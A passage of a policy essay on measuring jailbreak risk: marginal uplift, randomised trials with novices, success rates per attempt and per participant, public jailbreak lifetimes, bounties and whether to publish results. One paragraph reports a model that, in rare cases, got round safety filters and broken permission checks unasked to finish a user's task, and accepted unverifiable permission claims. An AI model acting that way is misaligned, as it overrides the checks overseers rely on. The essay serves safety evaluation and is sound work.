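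| Test | Who made the attempts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons exercises | Experts and non-experts | Mostly off |
| Anthropic, automated hacking tests | An AI model | On |
| Anthropic, outside hacking tests | Hired specialists | On |
| OpenAI, jailbreak tests for Astra | Internal and external testers, and automated attackers | On |

The companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger protection, focus more on unskilled people. OpenAI's covers help to novices, and Anthropic's has a threshold for help to people with basic training. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold for weapons help to people with limited resources, though such people may be skilled.

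If experts fail to get past a safeguard, a novice working alone will probably fail too, so a company could reasonably argue that it doesn't need to test such novices. The argument is weaker for a novice who has a packaged tool or a capable AI model, and it doesn't apply when the experts succeed.

Participants' opinions also cannot establish how much a model helped. In one of Anthropic's exercises, biologists worked with AI specialists to protect a crop from an engineered disease, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar answers from the November system card, where 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. They may be right, but testing this would require a comparison group that attempted the same tasks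 without the model.

### A severity scale that already uses marginal uplift

Anthropic came closer to measuring marginal uplift when it investigated the Amazon report that preceded the June 2026 export controls. It checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. All the models Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one exploit demonstration. The bypass was real, but by Anthropic's account it gave attackers no capability they didn't already have access to.

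Anthropic has since published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Assessors score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to use;
- how easily an attacker could obtain it.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that affected widely used software and became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been severe, but it would now score 0 because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

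The scale is useful because it separates skill at hacking from skill at using AI models. A jailbreak could be simple to use and still produce output that only a hacker could use. However, the score for capability gain is highest when a jailbreak helps experts. A jailbreak that let thousands of beginners do what experts can already do might score lower on capability gain than one that saved a few experts some time. Assessors can raise the final level if they think the calculation understates the risk, but they will have little evidence to base that on unless somebody has tested the jailbreak with beginners.

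### A trial with three groups

A randomised trial could provide that evidence. Researchers would recruit people who lack a particular skill, such as jailbreaking or image processing, and randomly assign them to one of three groups. The no-help group would get only the target and the instructions. The package group would also get ready-made tools or texts. The model group would get an AI model instead of those tools or texts.

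With the package group, laboratories can measure marginal uplift. This matters because Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled forum members got more from ready-made scripts than from AI coding tools.

The targets should be harmless stand-ins, so that participants who succeed learn nothing dangerous. For example, researchers could train a model to refuse questions about an invented board game, or add a test watermark to pictures made for the trial. They should run the trial on computers isolated from real products and keep successful methods private. They would also have to make packages that work on the stand-ins, since handing out real ones would be risky.

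Suppose that 5% of the no-help group succeed, 30% of the package group and 35% of the model group. These figures are invented. They give:

uplift = 35% − 5% = 30 percentage points

marginal uplift = 35% − 30% = 5 percentage points

A company could truthfully report both that its model made novices seven times as likely to succeed and that it added little to what they could already get from existing packages. Whether to restrict the model should depend mainly on the second finding, provided that novices really can find those packages.

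The smaller figure is much harder to measure. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the 5% significance level), a study would need about 25 people per group to detect the gap between 5% and 35%, but nearly 1,400 per group to detect the gap between 30% and 35%. With 100 per group, the 95% confidence interval for the marginal uplift would run from about −8 to +18 points, so the model might have hindered people or helped them considerably.

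Few laboratories will recruit thousands of novices, although an online task lasting an hour or two would cost far less per person than eight weeks of laboratory work. They could instead decide in advance how large a marginal uplift would change their plans. If that threshold is 15 points, a study would need about 160 people per group.

A fourth group could have both the packages and the model, as real people often do. If half of this group succeeded, adding the model would raise the success rate by 20 points over packages alone, even though replacing the packages with the model raised it by only 5. This could happen if novices used the model to repair packages that had stopped working.

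The trial has several weak points. The researchers choose the packages, and poor ones would make the model look better than it is. People who track the criminal market should therefore choose the packages, not the team whose model is being tested. The stand-ins may also be easier or harder to defeat than real safeguards. An AI model might help someone get round a ban on discussing a board game but refuse if the subject were weapons, in which case the trial would exaggerate the uplift. Researchers could run the trial with both the public version of the assistant and one without refusals, since some novices will use an altered open-weight model.

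### Counting successes and time

Laboratories need cheaper measures for the time between trials. The most common is success per attempt:

success per attempt = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

OpenAI reports that, in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If we count every request that the model did not refuse as a success, the success rate fell from 41% with Sol to 8.5% with Astra. Despite this large improvement, someone who made ten independent attempts at the 8.5% rate would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. A company should therefore also report how many people succeed within a fixed number of attempts.

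A public contest run by Anthropic shows how much a jailbreak success rate depends on whether it is calculated per chat or per participant. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats while trying to pass eight levels. Four teams passed them all, which is one success for more than 75,000 chats, or for about 85 participants. Only one of the four teams used a fully universal jailbreak. A company that reported only the rate per chat would make its safeguards sound nearly unbreakable, even though four teams had broken them.

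Time to bypass adds information about effort, but companies should measure it separately for people with different levels of skill. AISI's timings cover only experts. For novices, an average time can mislead because most of them may never succeed. If three novices out of 100 succeed within an hour and the others give up after ten hours, the average time among those who succeeded is under an hour, even though 97 failed. A better measure is the share of each group that had succeeded after one hour, five hours and so on.

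Testers also differ in how much they do in an hour. Trajectory Labs sent nearly 90 requests an hour, more than most people would type by hand. Reports should therefore include the number of requests and any automated tools the testers used.

### What happens after a jailbreak becomes public

Non-experts depend heavily on methods that other people share, so laboratories should measure how many days a method keeps working on the current model after it first appears in public. Anthropic already pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, so it may have much of the data.

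Some methods will still work when the study ends, and leaving them out would make the typical lifetime look too short. The study will also miss private methods, which probably last longer. A small change may make a method that has stopped working effective again, so researchers would have to decide when a variant counts as new.

Market prices for bypasses offer some evidence about what people do not share. If safeguards become harder to defeat, sellers should charge more, which is why Hughes and colleagues suggested following these prices. But prices also depend on demand, so they could fall because safeguards have weakened or because customers have moved to open-weight models and no longer need a bypass. Advertised prices may also come from scammers who have nothing to sell. Researchers should record whether buyers received something that worked, but should not pay for criminal services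 themselves.

### Whether the answer is any use

A count of successful jailbreaks can include many useless answers. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic holds that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. This is a reasonable standard for judging danger, but a company that uses it should still report lesser failures so that outsiders can see weaknesses that could later become serious.

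Laboratories should measure what non-experts manage to do with jailbroken answers, as well as the accuracy of those answers, which AISI's red team already checks. Experts in Anthropic's weapons exercises found that the model made errors of scale and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. An expert grader who mentally corrects such mistakes will overrate the answer's value to a novice.

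The comparison should account for the answer a user would get without a jailbreak. When the filters block a request to Fable 5.1, most versions of the service pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. An automated test might wrongly count an answer from Opus 4.8 as a successful jailbreak. When a jailbreak works, the gain is only the difference between Fable's answer and the one Opus would have given.

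Laboratories can test usefulness safely with harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as repairing an unfamiliar program. However, a harmless task may not be hard in the same ways as a dangerous one.

### How often a model helps defeat a safeguard

A laboratory can also ask its own models to help jailbreak another model, remove a watermark or undo refusal training, and count how often they agree:

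assistance rate = requests that receive usable help ÷ all requests for such help

This is the measure the company controls most directly. It deserves more attention than it gets, because a novice who relies on AI needs an assistant that will cooperate. Anthropic has published a long, detailed list of the cybersecurity uses its filters should block, restrict or allow, but the list has no specific entry for helping someone defeat another AI system's safeguards.

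Related results suggest that the rate could change from one model to the next. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of permission it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. It also found that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks without being asked, to finish a user's task. A model that does this unasked might also do it on request, though Anthropic's figures do not show how often.

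Red teams and watermark researchers also need help getting past safeguards, so a high assistance rate is not always bad. The test requests should therefore include legitimate ones, and the company should publish the results for both legitimate and illegitimate requests. A low rate may achieve little if a novice can ask a different company's model.

### Wrongful refusals

A model that refused everything could score well on nearly all these measures, so companies should also publish the share of harmless requests that their safeguards block. That share matters greatly to defenders, as Hugging Face discovered.

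Anthropic took a sample of cybersecurity requests that people had sent to earlier models and had an AI model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5.

False-positive figures depend on how a company defines a wrongful block. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless to create what it calls a safety margin, and counts a false positive only when a filter blocks something it was not meant to block. Under this definition, a company could report fewer false positives by deciding that more of its blocks are intentional, even though users would have the same requests blocked. Companies should therefore report all blocks of harmless work, including intentional ones.

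Even then, the figures will leave out people who have stopped asking. A security analyst who met several refusals last month may have taken the work elsewhere, and the remaining requests will understate how much of a nuisance the safeguards are.

### Building a safety case

These measures become more useful when a company has to combine them in a safety case, which AISI defines as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular training or deployment context. In practice, the company has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, since no safeguard removes all of it. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework already provides for reviews of safety cases before the company releases models that reach certain thresholds.

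AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out steps for such an argument. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and who might try to defeat them, describes the safeguards, and gathers evidence that they are good enough. The developer then plans how to reassess them after release and explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. A three-group trial would provide evidence before release. Measurements of how long public jailbreaks keep working and how much bypasses cost would belong in the reassessment after release, because both change as attackers adapt.

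*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer and colleagues (2025), shows how a developer could connect such evidence to risk. A hypothetical developer uses a red team to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then enters the estimate into a mathematical model of how much that effort would deter or delay people who want to cause harm. It keeps updating the estimate after release to respond if the risk rises.

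A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows where a trial of non-experts would fit:

extra harmful successes = people who try × marginal uplift × share who can use the result

Suppose 2,000 non-experts a year try to get past a safeguard, the model's marginal uplift to their success rate is 5 percentage points, and a tenth of those who succeed can use what they get to do harm. The model would then add 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 10 harmful successes a year. If the company had promised fewer than 20, it would seem to have kept its promise.

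But a trial with 100 people per group could not rule out a marginal uplift of 18 percentage points, which would give 36 successes. The company would need a larger trial, stronger safeguards or better evidence about the other two numbers. The number of people who try is especially uncertain, because account records do not show most users' intentions. That number may also rise once people hear that the model helps.

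The main advantage of a safety case over a list of test results is that reviewers can see which number the conclusion depends on and ask for better evidence about it. The main danger is false precision, since a calculation can look exact even when one of its inputs is a guess. The company also has an interest in a favourable answer, so someone independent should check the argument and have access to the data behind it.

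### Disclosure programmes and bounties

Companies learn about some bypasses only because outsiders report them. A disclosure programme gives people a private way to do this, and a bounty pays them for it. Anthropic (2026) no longer accepts new reports through its separate disclosure programme for security flaws and now directs them to its bounty programme. The old programme promised legal protection, called a safe harbour, to people who do research in good faith. Such promises matter because testing a safeguard may otherwise break a company's terms of use.

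Anthropic has offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas, and gave participants access to safeguards it had not yet released. In a later Anthropic bounty programme, researchers also attacked unreleased filters. Finding a weakness before release is especially valuable to the public because the company can fix it before any non-expert can copy the attack. After the export controls, Anthropic also opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, planned to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks.

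Bounties are a limited measure of risk. They attract people who are already good at jailbreaking, and criminals may offer those people more for what they find. Rewards for universal jailbreaks also give people little reason to report narrow ones, even those simple enough for thousands of beginners to use.

Companies could make bounty reports much more informative by asking finders how much experience they had, how long they took and whether an AI model helped. The finders would not be a representative sample, and some would exaggerate. But their answers could reveal the first cases of beginners using AI to find serious jailbreaks, at almost no cost to the companies. Companies could also offer a smaller reward for reporting jailbreak packages on sale, whoever made them.

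### Whether to publish the results

Some of these results could help attackers. A novice can learn where to start from a report that names the weakest model, and may be able to repeat a successful method from a description of it.

People who favour publication can point to software security. Anthropic writes that the security community has long considered responsible disclosure of flaws a net benefit, because defenders gain more from it than attackers. Publication lets other developers check their own models for the same weakness, helps customers and governments compare companies, and puts pressure on companies with poor safeguards. AISI evidently saw some benefit in February 2026, when it publicly introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

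The case for keeping jailbreaks secret is that a private report is enough to alert the one company that can fix a hosted model, whereas a public warning about a software flaw reaches the many organisations that must install the patch. Publication also does more lasting harm where a fix is incomplete or, as with open-weight models, impossible. Anthropic's severity scale reflects this danger by giving a jailbreak the highest score for ease of discovery if it is already public and 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

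Non-experts gain much more from a method they can copy than from a statistic such as an uplift of 5 points. Outsiders can judge a company's claims fairly well without the methods if they know who took part, what help each group had, how many succeeded and how uncertain the result is. Companies should therefore publish these details and give the methods only to the affected developers and to independent reviewers who agree to keep them confidential.

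Publishing figures for individual models helps customers choose a safer product, but it also shows attackers which models are weaker. Publication probably favours customers, because attackers can often learn the same thing by trying several models for an afternoon, whereas customers are unlikely to run such tests. A short delay before publication would give the company time to fix the worst weaknesses.

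Companies should decide whether to publish a trial's results before seeing them, because otherwise they could release only the flattering ones. Before each trial starts, they could register it with a body such as AISI, along with its main measure and a publication date. If a result proved too dangerous to release in full, the public would at least know that the trial took place and that an independent body had seen the outcome.
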